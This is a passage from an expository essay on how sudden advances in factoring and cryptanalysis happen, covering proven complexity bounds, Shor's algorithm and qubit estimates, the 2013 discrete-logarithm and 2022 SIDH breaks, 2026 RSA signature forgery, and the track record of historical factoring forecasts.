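| Method | Time | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | N^(1/2) | 10³⁰⁸ |
| Best deterministic exponent before Cogentic | N^(1/5) | 10¹²³ |
| Lenstra and Pomerance | L[1/2, 1] | 10⁴⁴ |
| Cogentic's claim | L[1/3, 105] | 10¹⁹²¹ |
| Number field sieve (heuristic) | L[1/3, 1.923] | 10³⁵ |

Cogentic's bound is worse than the one for trial division for numbers with fewer than about 13,700 digits. The proof only limits how slow the algorithm can be, so it might run much faster than the bound, but the bound gives no reason to expect that. The constant would have to fall from 105 to about 2.4 to beat the 1992 bound at 2,048 bits.

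BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quotes Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, as saying that the papers "didn't break anything". He reads the factoring paper as a proof of the number field sieve's complexity that leaves recommended key lengths unchanged. He is right about key lengths, which people choose using the heuristic estimate. But the paper's bound matches that estimate only in the value of a. Its constant is 55 times larger, so for numbers of any length the bound is the sieve's estimated time raised to the 55th power.

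### What polynomial time would mean for RSA

A polynomial-time algorithm would have a = 0, so for long enough numbers it would beat every method with a = 1/3. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), written amid rumours of such an algorithm, points out that even a proven one might not break current keys. Whether it did would depend on the power of the number's length in its running time and on the constant factor.

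IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of an algorithm that factors an n-bit number in n¹⁰ operations. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 2¹¹⁰ operations, or about 1.3 × 10³³. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 41 million years.

The next table compares this algorithm with the resources usually needed to break RSA, as given in Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*.

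| Key length in bits | Usual estimate | n¹⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2⁸⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| 2,048 | 2¹¹² | 2¹¹⁰ |
| 3,072 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹¹⁶ |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2¹²⁰ |

The polynomial algorithm would be a million times slower at 1,024 bits, four times faster at 2,048 and about 17 million times faster at 4,096. A constant factor of more than four in its running time would remove the advantage at 2,048 bits. Its discovery would be the largest theoretical advance ever made in factoring, but it would not make existing 2,048-bit keys practical to break. RSA users would still need longer keys to keep the same margin of safety, because a key that takes 2¹²⁸ operations to break would need about 7,100 bits instead of 3,072.

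An algorithm with a lower exponent would need far fewer operations. At n⁶, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take 2⁶⁶ operations, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, which is close to the number of clock cycles used to factor RSA-240. At n³, it would take under nine billion, or a few seconds on one processor core if each operation took one cycle. All of these algorithms run in polynomial time, so a forecaster who knows only that an algorithm is polynomial can't tell whether RSA will stay secure for weeks or decades.

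### What a jump in proof is evidence of

A new theorem should be compared with the best heuristic estimate, not with the previous theorem. Lenstra and Pomerance improved on earlier proofs in 1992, but by then the quadratic sieve had been setting records for years. Cogentic's claim, if correct, proves a value of a that users of the number field sieve have relied on since the 1990s. Dating progress by the theorems would place the first gain about ten years late and the second more than thirty years late.

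A plateau in proven bounds on factoring time is no evidence that encryption is secure. The best proven exponent for deterministic factoring stayed at 1/4 while the quadratic sieve and then the number field sieve came into use. These theorems also set only upper limits on running time, so even a proof of the number field sieve's speed would not rule out a much faster method.

A sudden improvement in the proved bound can make forecasts of much larger factorizations somewhat more reliable. Those forecasts assume that the heuristic formula holds far beyond the sizes people have tested, and a proof with a = 1/3 would support the general shape of the growth. It would do little to confirm the constant, which the time needed to break a particular key depends on.

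The strongest warning a theorem could give would be a proven running time, with all constants stated, below the number field sieve's estimated time for keys of the length in actual use. Even a heuristic argument for such a time would deserve more attention than a proof of L[1/3, 105], because factoring teams have always used methods that worked before anyone could prove they would.

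## Large gains from a different machine or a changed problem

The largest sudden gains in and around factoring came from a different machine or a changed problem, not from better general-purpose algorithms for ordinary computers. In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time factoring method, but it needs a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. Between February and June 2013, mathematicians cut the time for one kind of discrete logarithm from L[1/3] to almost polynomial. In 2022 two researchers broke SIDH, an encryption scheme that others had studied for 11 years, with about an hour of computing on one processor core. In September 2026 a team forged RSA signatures for a 1,024-bit key with a small fraction of the computation needed to factor it. The relevance of each case to factoring depends on how much of the problem stayed the same.

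### Shor's algorithm

A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, so it can apply a calculation to a vast number of inputs at once. But measuring the result gives the output for only one input, picked at random. An algorithm therefore has to combine the outputs into something useful before the measurement. Quanta Magazine reports that at first nobody knew how to do this for any problem.

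Shor's algorithm, like Kraitchik's method, looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N, but one of its squares is always 1. The user picks a number g and finds its order, the smallest r for which g^r leaves a remainder of 1 on division by N. If r is even and x = g^(r/2), then N divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), so x − 1 and x + 1 each share a factor with N unless x + 1 is a multiple of N.

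*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) works through factoring N = 77 with g = 18. Divided by 77, the powers of 18 leave remainders of 18, 16, 57 and so on, first returning to 1 at the 30th power. The 15th power leaves 43, and 43² = 1849 = 24 × 77 + 1. This means 77 divides (43 − 1)(43 + 1), or 42 × 44, and 42 shares the factor 7 with 77 while 44 shares the factor 11. Starting with g = 15 fails because its powers first return to 1 at the 5th power, and 5 is odd. At least half of all choices of g work, so a few attempts are usually enough.

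The hard part is finding r, which takes longer on an ordinary computer than trying every possible factor. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a huge range of exponents at once. The remainders repeat every r exponents, and the quantum Fourier transform uses this repetition to produce a measurement close to a multiple of 1/r. An ordinary computer then uses continued fractions to recover r.

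Shor had one recent hint, a paper by Daniel Simon that he read in 1994. It showed how a quantum computer could solve a contrived problem, and Shor extended the idea to finding the period of a repeating function. While looking for uses for this method, he rediscovered an obscure theorem that connects such periods with prime factors.

By far the largest gain in factoring came from Shor's quantum algorithm, which lowered a in L-notation from 1/3 to 0 two years before the number field sieve set its first size record. The version that Pappalardo and colleagues describe needs about 7 billion (2³³) of its most resource-intensive operations to factor a 2,048-bit number, compared with the usual estimate of 2¹¹² operations on an ordinary computer.

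Shor's algorithm solves the same factoring problem as earlier methods, but it needs a quantum computer, which has operations that ordinary computers don't have. Nobody has yet built a large enough one. Schneier's collected posts, *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026), include a paper by a Chinese group that factored a 48-bit number and claimed it was the largest factored on a quantum device. The number has 15 digits, fewer than people could factor in 1970, and the group did not use Shor's algorithm. In the 32 years since its discovery, Shor's algorithm has had no effect on the overall size record for factoring.

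Errors are the main obstacle to breaking keys with a quantum computer. Breaking a 2,048-bit key takes billions of operations in a row without a mistake, but Pappalardo and colleagues say a machine without error correction can carry out only thousands.

### How many qubits RSA-2048 would take

Quantum error correction combines many unreliable physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. Researchers have repeatedly estimated how many physical qubits a machine would need to factor RSA-2048. These estimates are useful for studying algorithms because the number to factor stays the same and a bigger hardware budget can't lower the estimate, though more optimistic assumptions about the hardware can.

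The table lists the main recent estimates. The last column multiplies qubits by days, which shows when a lower qubit count comes from running the machine for longer.

| Date | Hardware | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 |
| May 2025 | same grid | under 1 million | under a week | under 7 |
| February 2026 | denser error correction | under 100,000 | about a month | about 3 |
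| March 2026 | neutral atoms | 10,000 | 120 years | 440 |
| March 2026 | neutral atoms | 100,000 | 97 days | 9.7 |
| October 2026 | revised February design | 72,000 | 3.7 days | 0.27 |
| October 2026 | cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. The 2019 figure comes from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, by Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå. Gidney's 2025 paper, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, keeps the same assumptions: a square grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, and a round of error correction every microsecond. *4,099 Qubits*, an article on a site about quantum security, also treats the step between these two papers as the only like-for-like one, and attributes the twentyfold reduction to algorithms and error correction alone.

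Gidney started from a method by Clémence Chevignard and colleagues that needs only about half as many logical qubits as the key has bits. Earlier versions needed several times as many. The method used far too many operations to be practical, but Gidney cut the number of the most resource-intensive ones by more than a hundredfold.

The twentyfold fall in qubits did not bring a similar fall in qubit-days, shown in the last column. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 6.7 million qubit-days, and a million qubits for a week is 7 million. Gidney's figures are upper limits, so the total probably fell somewhat, but most of the gain came from using a smaller machine for longer. That helps anyone who has to build the machine, but the curve shows a twentyfold fall in the machine's size, not in the work of factoring.

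Gidney's 2025 estimate of the qubits needed for factoring was well short of AI Impacts' threshold for a jump, which is ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives the 2012 estimate as a billion qubits, which means the estimate fell fiftyfold in the seven years to 2019. At that rate, the next twentyfold fall would have taken 5.4 years. It took six, so Gidney's estimate came slightly late. However, the estimate that Austin Fowler and colleagues published in 2012 was about 220 million qubits. Starting from that figure makes the earlier progress slower and puts the 2025 estimate almost three years early.

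### The estimates of 2026

The 2026 estimates fell much further, but they are also for different machines. Pinnacle, the February design, uses a more compact error-correcting code that needs connections between distant qubits. *4,099 Qubits* points out that the Pinnacle and neutral-atom estimates both come from preprints about unbuilt architectures.

A qubit count can be misleading on its own. The neutral-atom estimate in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* has the smallest count in the table, but a machine of that size would need 120 years to factor RSA-2048, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. *RSA-2048 Cracked in 177 Days With ~13K Processing Qubits* (2021) describes a design by Élie Gouzien and Nicolas Sangouard with 13,436 qubits in its processor, fewer than in the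 cat-qubit estimate five years later. The design also needed a quantum memory with room for about 430 million qubit states.

The French company Alice & Bob, where most of Pappalardo's co-authors work, builds cat qubits. These are superconducting circuits designed to make bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, extremely rare. Error correction then needs far fewer physical qubits, because it mainly has to deal with the other kind, phase flips.

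The figure of 22,593 qubits assumes that a cat qubit lasts about a hundred years between bit flips, which the company's own researchers say is far beyond anything measured so far. If a bit flip happened about once an hour, the machine would need an extra layer of protection and about 45,000 qubits. Doubling the rate of phase flips raises the count only to 25,673 and the time to 3.63 days. With a simpler error-correcting code, the count is 49,649. The Polish technology site CHIP says that nobody has peer-reviewed the estimate and that the company has an obvious interest in promoting its approach.

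The cat-qubit estimate came about six years ahead of the 2019 to 2025 trend, and most of that lead seems to be due to the change of hardware. A better comparison is between estimates for the same hardware. In *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture* (2023), Gouzien, Ruiz and colleagues estimated that 126,133 cat qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in nine hours. (Elliptic curves are the basis of another widely used kind of encryption.) Pappalardo and colleagues estimated that the same task would take 29,588 cat qubits and about one hour. The number of qubits therefore fell by a factor of 1.5 a year, close to the factor of 1.6 a year for RSA-2048 between 2019 and 2025. Progress was faster if the shorter running time is also counted, with a total reduction of about 37-fold in under four years.

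All of these numbers are for machines that nobody has built. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson recalls asking the Pinnacle team to change a draft title about "breaking" RSA-2048, because journalists would think the team had already done it.

The Chinese group that factored the 48-bit number also suggested that 372 qubits might be enough to challenge RSA-2048, when the standard estimate was 20 million. The new estimate came without a running time, and the group admitted that any quantum speedup was "unclear", though 372 qubits would look like an enormous jump on the curve. According to Schneier, the method seemed to rely on a 2021 paper by Claus Schnorr whose technique works on small numbers but fails on larger ones.

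Changing the machine can also change which problems are hard. On ordinary computers, a 256-bit elliptic-curve key is harder to break than a much longer RSA key, which is why people chose short elliptic-curve keys. The difficulty of running Shor's algorithm depends mostly on key length, so Aaronson expects quantum computers to break elliptic-curve keys somewhat before RSA keys. A long record of failed attacks using one kind of machine is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem will be on another.

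### Regev's faster growth rate

For 29 years, improvements to Shor's algorithm left its basic growth rate unchanged. Oded Regev improved that rate in 2023. According to Schneier's post on the result, the quantum part of Regev's algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to n^1.5 for an n-bit number, compared with n² for Shor's. If the constants are equal, that is about 45 times fewer steps for n = 2,048.

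Multiplying large numbers is the part of Shor's algorithm that takes the most computation. Regev replaced the single number g, which Shor's algorithm raises to large powers, with many small numbers raised to much smaller powers, so that fewer of the multiplications are large. The remainders then repeat in many dimensions, and an ordinary computer has to find the pattern in a high-dimensional grid. Shor said he would have expected any algorithm of this kind to fail.

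Regev's algorithm must run the quantum part a few dozen times, which cancels much of the saving. The original version also needs a number of qubits proportional to n^1.5 instead of n. Later versions need fewer qubits, but Pappalardo and colleagues still consider the best of them less practical than the latest forms of Shor's algorithm. So the work that lowered qubit estimates over the three years after Regev's algorithm appeared did not use it.

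### Discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic

For discrete logarithms, the sudden gain came on ordinary computers. The problem is to find the exponent when the base and the result are known. In the example with 77, that means finding which power of 18 leaves a remainder of 57, which is the third. Cryptographers use the same problem in finite fields, which are number systems with a limited number of elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

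The difficulty depends on the field. Some fields consist of the remainders on division by a large prime. Others, called fields of small characteristic, consist of polynomials whose coefficients come from a very small set, such as 0 and 1. Both kinds had algorithms with a = 1/3, close relatives of the number field sieve. Don Coppersmith found the first such algorithm for fields of small characteristic in 1984, and nobody lowered a below 1/3 for the next 29 years.

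In February 2013 the cryptographer Antoine Joux lowered the L-notation parameter a to 1/4. In June Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Emmanuel Thomé announced a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Its running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than any L-notation running time with a above 0. That running time was heuristic, like that of the number field sieve. About six years later, Thorsten Kleinjung and Benjamin Wesolowski proved a quasi-polynomial running time for fields of fixed characteristic.

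The largest field in which anyone had solved the problem grew just as abruptly:

| Date | Size of field in bits |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | 613 |
| June 2012 | 923 |
| 11 February 2013 | 1,778 |
| 19 February 2013 | 1,971 |
| 22 March 2013 | 4,080 |
| 11 April 2013 | 6,120 |
| 21 May 2013 | 6,168 |
| January 2014 | 9,234 |

Between 2005 and 2012 the record grew by about 46 bits a year. By AI Impacts' method, the February 2013 record of 1,778 bits was therefore about 18 years early. The record rose from 923 to 6,168 bits in 11 months, a gain that would have taken 114 years at the old rate. Joux and a rival team led from Dublin set these records in turn. The computations were small, and the 6,168-bit one took less than 550 hours of processor time.

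The table exaggerates the gain a little, because both teams chose fields whose sizes suited the new method. Fields of 2ⁿ elements where n is prime don't have this advantage. Their record was 613 bits in 2005, 809 in April 2013 and 1,279 in October 2014. The last record is still more than 16 years ahead of the trend set by the first two. This counts as a jump by AI Impacts' test, but not a robust one, because the trend has only two points.

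Algorithms of this family search for auxiliary polynomials that split into factors of low degree, just as the number field sieve searches for numbers with only small prime factors. Such polynomials are rare, so most of the work goes into finding them. But over a field with q elements, x^q − x always splits completely, with one factor of degree 1 for each element. Joux and the Dublin team achieved their gain by using this identity to write down polynomials that were certain to split.

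No such identity is known for whole numbers, so the new method did not speed up factoring or discrete logarithms in the prime fields that most systems used. Both still have a = 1/3. A forecaster in 2012 had some reason to worry more about fields of small characteristic, because Coppersmith's algorithm already had a smaller constant than the number field sieve and the extra structure of these fields was well known. Still, people had planned to rely on them. Robert Granger, Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel reported in 2014 that one elliptic curve proposed for encryption could be broken in about 2⁵⁹ operations instead of the expected 2¹²⁸. They fully broke a second system of the same supposed strength.

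### The break of SIDH

David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH (supersingular isogeny Diffie–Hellman) in 2011 as an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Its secret is a route between elliptic curves, made of maps called isogenies. A version called SIKE became a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round of study on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a way to recover its secret keys.

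Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE, which uses a 434-bit prime, in about an hour on a single core. A later version of the program took about ten minutes. SIKE's designers had intended the 434-bit version to be as hard to break as AES, the standard cipher, with a 128-bit key. An hour on one core is around 2⁴³ cycles, so the first break took about 10²⁵ times less computation than the security target. Within weeks, other researchers had a polynomial-time attack that worked for any choice of starting curve, so larger keys would not have made SIKE secure.

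Castryck and Decru's attack needed no quantum computer or badly chosen keys, and it worked against the settings SIDH's designers recommended. It used a weakness particular to SIDH, which publishes the positions of some extra points along with each curve so that the two users' routes end at the same place. Castryck and Decru combined these points with a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. The best known attacks on the plain problem, finding a route between two curves with no extra points, still take exponential time, and newer schemes rely on that problem being hard.

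Specialists had suspected for years that the extra points were a weakness. In 2016 researchers used them to attack systems that reused keys, and in 2017 Christophe Petit showed that they allowed a polynomial-time attack on some variants with unbalanced parameters. Later papers extended his method, but none reached the parameters that SIKE used. The warnings concerned the right part of the scheme but gave little idea of when it would fail.

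At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its Claude models, that exploits the special structure of some lattices. Lattices are regular grids in many dimensions, and two of NIST's newer cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on structured ones. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* describes the algorithm's running time as quasi-polynomial if the schemes are enlarged in a certain way. At real key sizes, a group of outside cryptographers judged that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest versions. Unlike in 2022, nobody lost any practical security. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) quotes an independent reviewer who called the result a surprise "as a theoretical matter". Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical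 Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones.

### RSA keys with accidental structure

RSA keys can have special structure by mistake. In 2022 the security researcher Hanno Böck found real keys that, like 8051, were easy to factor because their two primes were too close together. Some belonged to printers sold by Canon and Fujifilm, whose software had not chosen the primes randomly enough.

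Böck also collected many keys from public sources, and in June 2026 Schneier described a search of these keys for long blocks of zeros. The search found many keys with such blocks, some in expired certificates belonging to Yahoo and Verizon and others made by a file-transfer program between 2016 and 2019. The keys' owners had chosen key lengths based on how hard it is to factor random numbers, so the factoring record did not indicate their actual risk.

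### Forging RSA signatures without factoring

In the 2026 forgery result, the attackers used ordinary computers against sound keys and did not need to factor them. An RSA user can also sign numbers with the private key. With the earlier key, signing 3388 means raising it to the private exponent, 3149, which leaves 10 on division by 8051. Anyone can check the signature by raising 10 to the public exponent, 5, and dividing by 8051, which leaves 3388. A forger only has to produce a number that passes this check, which may not require learning the factors, 83 and 97, or the private exponent.

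Rivest, Shamir and Adleman noted in their original paper that they could not prove that forging RSA signatures is as hard as factoring. Thirty years later, *When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring* (Joux, Naccache and Thomé, 2007) showed that forgery is easier than factoring by any known method if the forger first obtains many signatures on numbers of a suitable form. The paper gives a time of L[1/3, 1.526], compared with L[1/3, 1.923] for factoring.

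In September 2026 a team from the University of California San Diego and Inria, the French computer science institute, reported carrying out an improved version on a 1,024-bit key. Tom's Hardware gives the estimated operations:

| Key length in bits | Factoring | Forging |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁶⁵ |
| 2,048 | 2¹¹² | 2⁹⁰ |
| 3,072 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰⁵ |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2¹¹⁹ |

The main computation took 1,380 core-years over five months on a university cluster. That is about half the computing used to factor RSA-250, although the key was 59 digits longer. At five cents per core-hour, the computation would cost about $600,000. *Des chercheurs publient une nouvelle méthode pour casser les signatures RSA*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, puts each later forgery with the same key at 180 core-years.

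The reduction in computation is large but smaller than the table suggests. Going from 2⁸⁰ to 2⁶⁵ is a reduction of about 33,000 times. But the Russian magazine Xakep puts factoring a 1,024-bit key at 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years, which is only 360 to 725 times more than the forgery took. At two billion cycles a second, that is about 2⁷⁵ cycles, so 2⁸⁰ is evidently a conventional round figure. The 2007 formulas, with their lower-order terms dropped, predict a reduction of about 240,000 times, which is even larger than the table's. People could find out how much computation the attack really needed only by running it.

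The forger also needs temporary access to a service that signs numbers exactly as submitted. Most systems first add padding, which is a fixed pattern or random data. The team considers an attack on the usual padded signatures impractical. The services at risk include some that sign messages without seeing them, to protect users' privacy, and some hardware modules that store keys. The experiment sent about 2³² (four billion) requests to a commercial hardware module.

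An attacker would need about 2⁴³ tokens to break Privacy Pass, a system Apple and Cloudflare use to let people pass online checks anonymously. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team, compared this to the traffic Cloudflare handles in a day. Most Privacy Pass services also change keys regularly, which gives an attacker less time.

Experts disagreed about how new this was. Karsten Nohl, a cryptographer, said it would be a conceptual breakthrough if peer review confirmed it, since people had believed that breaking RSA was as hard as factoring. Schneier stressed that the idea dates from 2007 and only the implementation is new. Schneier is right about the mathematics, and the 2007 paper's title had already stated the gap between the two problems. But users of 1,024-bit keys could not tell from a formula with unknown lower-order terms that half a year on a university cluster would be enough.

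The team wrote its code by hand and used neither AI nor GPUs. Heninger said that using them would "almost certainly" reduce the computing time further, and within about two months Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents had done so. According to the Russian technology site iXBT.com, the agents worked with researchers from the same two institutions and repeated the 1,024-bit forgery, cutting the processor time by a factor of 3.5. The new total would be about 400 core-years, which fits the site's statement that the attack needs less than a thousandth of the computing required to factor the key.

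The agents also weakened the condition. If an attacker controls about half or more of the block that a service signs, forging a signature with fixed padding is now as easy as forging one with no padding. The site reports a 1,600-fold improvement over the best known attack on 1,024-bit keys. That probably refers to the best earlier attack on signatures with this kind of padding. It can't refer to the September computation, because a 1,600-fold improvement would have cut that to less than one core-year. Nothing in the article supports the headline's claim that old encryption can now be broken "in seconds".

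A second DeepMind result changes the problem in another way, by attacking many keys of the same length together so that part of the work counts towards all of them. The agents cut the average computation for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30 compared with earlier methods.

### Are these other problems?

A defender of smooth progress can reply that every case here involves a problem other than factoring, such as forging signatures, or a different kind of machine, such as a quantum computer. The size record covers general-purpose factoring on ordinary computers, and none of these cases affected it. Small-characteristic discrete logarithms suddenly became much easier to compute, but that did not affect the accuracy of predictions made from the record in 2012 about the largest number factored in 2020.

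The reply is fair where people drew the distinction before the gain. Lenstra explicitly set quantum computers aside in 2000, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman separated forging from factoring when they introduced RSA. The reply is much weaker for SIDH. Many cryptographers did treat the extra points as a separate risk, but the attack broke the scheme they were evaluating, with its recommended settings and on an ordinary computer. Calling it a different problem afterwards would make the claim of smooth progress impossible to refute, since any surprising algorithm exploits some feature that earlier ones did not.

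The distinction is also little reassurance to people who chose key sizes using the factoring record. For a service that signs unpadded numbers, the September forgery made signatures about as unsafe as a factorization would have. A 1,024-bit number has 309 digits, 39 more than RSA-896, which Weis factored in the same month. At 2.3 digits a year, the average rate from 2009 to that record, a factorization of a 1,024-bit number would have come about 17 years early. Measured from RSA-250 instead, at the slower rate from 2009 to 2020, it would have come about 27 years early. Both figures are well past AI Impacts' threshold for a jump.

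These examples don't show how often such failures happen. SIDH and small-characteristic fields are famous because they failed, and a fair count would include schemes that have lasted. Elliptic curves over prime fields were proposed in 1985, and well-chosen ones have had no comparable break on ordinary computers. SIDH was also only 11 years old when it was broken and had attracted far fewer attackers than factoring, so its collapse is better evidence about young problems with unusual structure than about factoring.

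Researchers have attacked factoring for many more years, which is a reason to expect fewer surprises from a better general-purpose algorithm. It is a weaker reason to expect RSA systems to be safe, because they can also fail through poor keys, careless signing or a new machine. A forecast of when an RSA system will fail has to include those risks as well as the trend in how many digits can be factored.

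## Forecasts of factoring and how they turned out

Until about 1990, mathematicians who wrote down forecasts of factoring expected too little progress. The main forecasts since 1995 predicted too much, because they assumed that people would keep putting more computing into records and finding better algorithms. Richard Brent's trend line of 2000 predicted the date of the 2009 record to within a month, but its date for the September 2026 record was 12.5 years too early.

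### Estimates that were too low

In a 1995 article for *CryptoBytes*, RSA Laboratories' technical newsletter, the AT&T Bell Laboratories mathematician Andrew Odlyzko collected old estimates of what could be factored, all of which had turned out too low. In 1874 the economist W. Stanley Jevons guessed that nobody but himself would ever know the factors of 8,616,460,799. Bancroft Brown found the factors, 96,079 and 89,681, around 1925. They are close enough together for the difference-of-squares method that works on 8051. Starting from 92,825², the first square above Jevons's number, the method succeeds on the 56th attempt, with 92,880² − 3,199².

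In 1967 John Brillhart and John Selfridge wrote that trying to factor a number of 25 or more digits would generally bring "nothing but frustration". Three years later Brillhart and Morrison factored one with 39 digits. In 1976 Richard Guy said he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored numbers around 10⁸⁰ without special form before the end of the century. According to Schneier's *Factoring* (1995), the record reached 80 digits in 1985. By 2000 factoring 100-digit numbers was routine.

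Experts also underestimated the number field sieve. Schneier recalls that mathematicians would have said in 1989 that it would never be practical, and in 1992 that it would beat the quadratic sieve only for numbers above 130 to 150 digits. By 1995 they knew it was faster for numbers well below 116 digits.

### The 40 quadrillion years

The best-known failure is the estimate that accompanied RSA-129 in Scientific American in August 1977. Odlyzko attributes it to Ron Rivest and gives it as more than 40 quadrillion years, on a computer much faster than any that existed even in 1995. Volunteers finished the job in 1994, after about eight months. (Schneier says the estimate was for a 125-digit number, which would make it slightly worse.)

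The failure to foresee better algorithms, which is the usual explanation, accounts for only a small part of the error. Suppose the imagined computer ran a billion instructions a second, about twice the speed of the best microprocessors of 1995. Forty quadrillion years on it would be 4 × 10¹⁹ MIP-years, and the volunteers used 5,000. Odlyzko's figures imply that continued fractions, the standard method of the 1970s, would have needed about 600 million MIP-years. A forecast based on that method would therefore have been 600,000 years on the same computer.

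By this reckoning, the estimate was already about 70 billion times too high for the methods of 1977, and later algorithms added a further factor of about 120,000. The estimate appears to be based on a method that takes N^(1/4) steps, which is about 10³² for RSA-129. Pomerance notes that other estimates from around that time were more modest. But even an estimate of 600,000 years would have made RSA-129 seem permanently safe, and it would not have accounted for the quadratic sieve or the 1,600 computers that volunteers supplied.

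Rivest made more careful projections in 1990, which Schneier reprints. For each, he assumed a budget, an algorithm and a rate of technical progress, but the two lower projections were still too low. With $25 million, the number field sieve and technology improving by 33% a year, he projected 602 bits for 2005 and 677 for 2020. The records were 663 bits in 2005 and 829 in 2020, and the 2020 record cost roughly $1 million. With $25,000 and the quadratic sieve, he projected 472 bits for 2015. By then a project had factored a number of nearly 700 bits after spending $7,600 on sieving.

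### Odlyzko's outlook of 1995

Odlyzko allowed for both faster computers and better algorithms, and first projected how much computing people could use for factoring. Under Moore's law, with processor speed doubling every 18 months, a typical processor would run about a billion instructions a second in 2004, and he expected at least two billion computers by then. He thought an open project might get 0.1% of the world's computing power for a year, and a few people working secretly at one organisation might control 100,000 machines.

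| Year | Secret effort, MIP-years | Open project, MIP-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 2014 | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ to 10¹³ |

He then used the number field sieve's formula to extrapolate from the computing needed to factor a 119-digit number. He estimated that factoring would take 30,000 MIP-years for a 512-bit number, 2 × 10⁸ for a 768-bit number and 3 × 10¹¹ for a 1,024-bit number. By these estimates, even a secret effort using the algorithms of 1995 could factor a number of about 768 bits in 2004.

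Finally, Odlyzko assumed that better algorithms would keep contributing as much as faster hardware, as they had over the previous twenty years. That raised his estimate of what a secret effort could factor to 1,024 bits in 2004 and at least 1,500 bits in 2014. He asked readers not to treat these as firm forecasts.

The first 768-bit factorization came in December 2009, more than five years after the date that Odlyzko's most cautious projection implied. In *2048-bit RSA keys*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) attributed the delay to 15 years of "practically no progress in algorithms" and to teams using less computing power than he had projected.

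The first reason is right about the growth rate but too harsh about the computation required. The estimate in the 1995 outlook was 30,000 MIP-years for a 512-bit number, and factoring RSA-155 four years later took 8,000. The second reason explains more of the delay. If a processor core completes one instruction per clock cycle, RSA-768 took about 4 million MIP-years. That is about a fiftieth of what Odlyzko thought it would need, and less than a twentieth of what he expected a secret effort to have in 2004. The record still came later than forecast because nobody had assembled the machines earlier.

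The gap widened after that. By the same conversion, RSA-250 took about 6 million MIP-years in 2020, while Odlyzko had projected at least 100 billion for an open project in 2014. Real processors can complete several instructions per cycle, but that can't explain a more than ten-thousand-fold difference. Odlyzko's forecast of processor speed held up well. His larger error was expecting people to devote a roughly constant share of the world's computers to factoring.

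One of his smaller forecasts came true almost at once, but by a different method. He thought 2¹⁰²⁴ + 1 might be factored by 2000 with the special form of the number field sieve, using about 30 million MIP-years of work. Brent (2000), in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, reports completing the factorization in 1995 with about 240 MIP-years. The number turned out to have a 40-digit prime factor, which was small enough for the elliptic curve method, a special-purpose algorithm, to find. The size of that factor could not have been predicted from the number's length.

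### Doubling every decade

In February 1995 Schneier predicted key lengths of 2,048 bits for 2005, 4,096 for 2015 and 8,192 for 2025, though he called making predictions foolish. He had observed that the length of the numbers people could factor doubled each decade, and he extended that pattern.

These key lengths include a safety margin, since the table starts at 1,024 bits in 1995, when the record was 426 bits. The growth rate is therefore a better test of the forecast. Odlyzko's figures for the record, 20 digits in 1964, 45 in 1974, 71 in 1984 and 129 in 1994, come close to doubling each decade. But the record then took 32 years to double again, from 129 digits to 270. At Schneier's rate, it would have passed 1,200 digits by September 2026.

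It was too much to expect the length of numbers that could be factored to keep doubling at regular intervals, even if computing power kept growing exponentially, because each doubling in length multiplies the work by far more than the previous one did. Schneier's pattern had held while new algorithms arrived and teams moved from single computers to hundreds of machines.

### Brent's line

Brent, then at the University of Oxford, based his trend on how quickly the work of factoring grows with the size of the number. For the number field sieve, the logarithm of the work is proportional to (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3). Since ln N is proportional to the number of digits D, (ln N)^(1/3) grows as the cube root of D. Brent treated (ln ln N)^(2/3) as constant because it changes so slowly. If Moore's law holds, the logarithm of the available computing power rises linearly over time, so the cube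 root of D should too.

Brent fitted this line to records from 1964 to April 2000, where Y is the year:

Y = 13.24 × D^(1/3) + 1928.6

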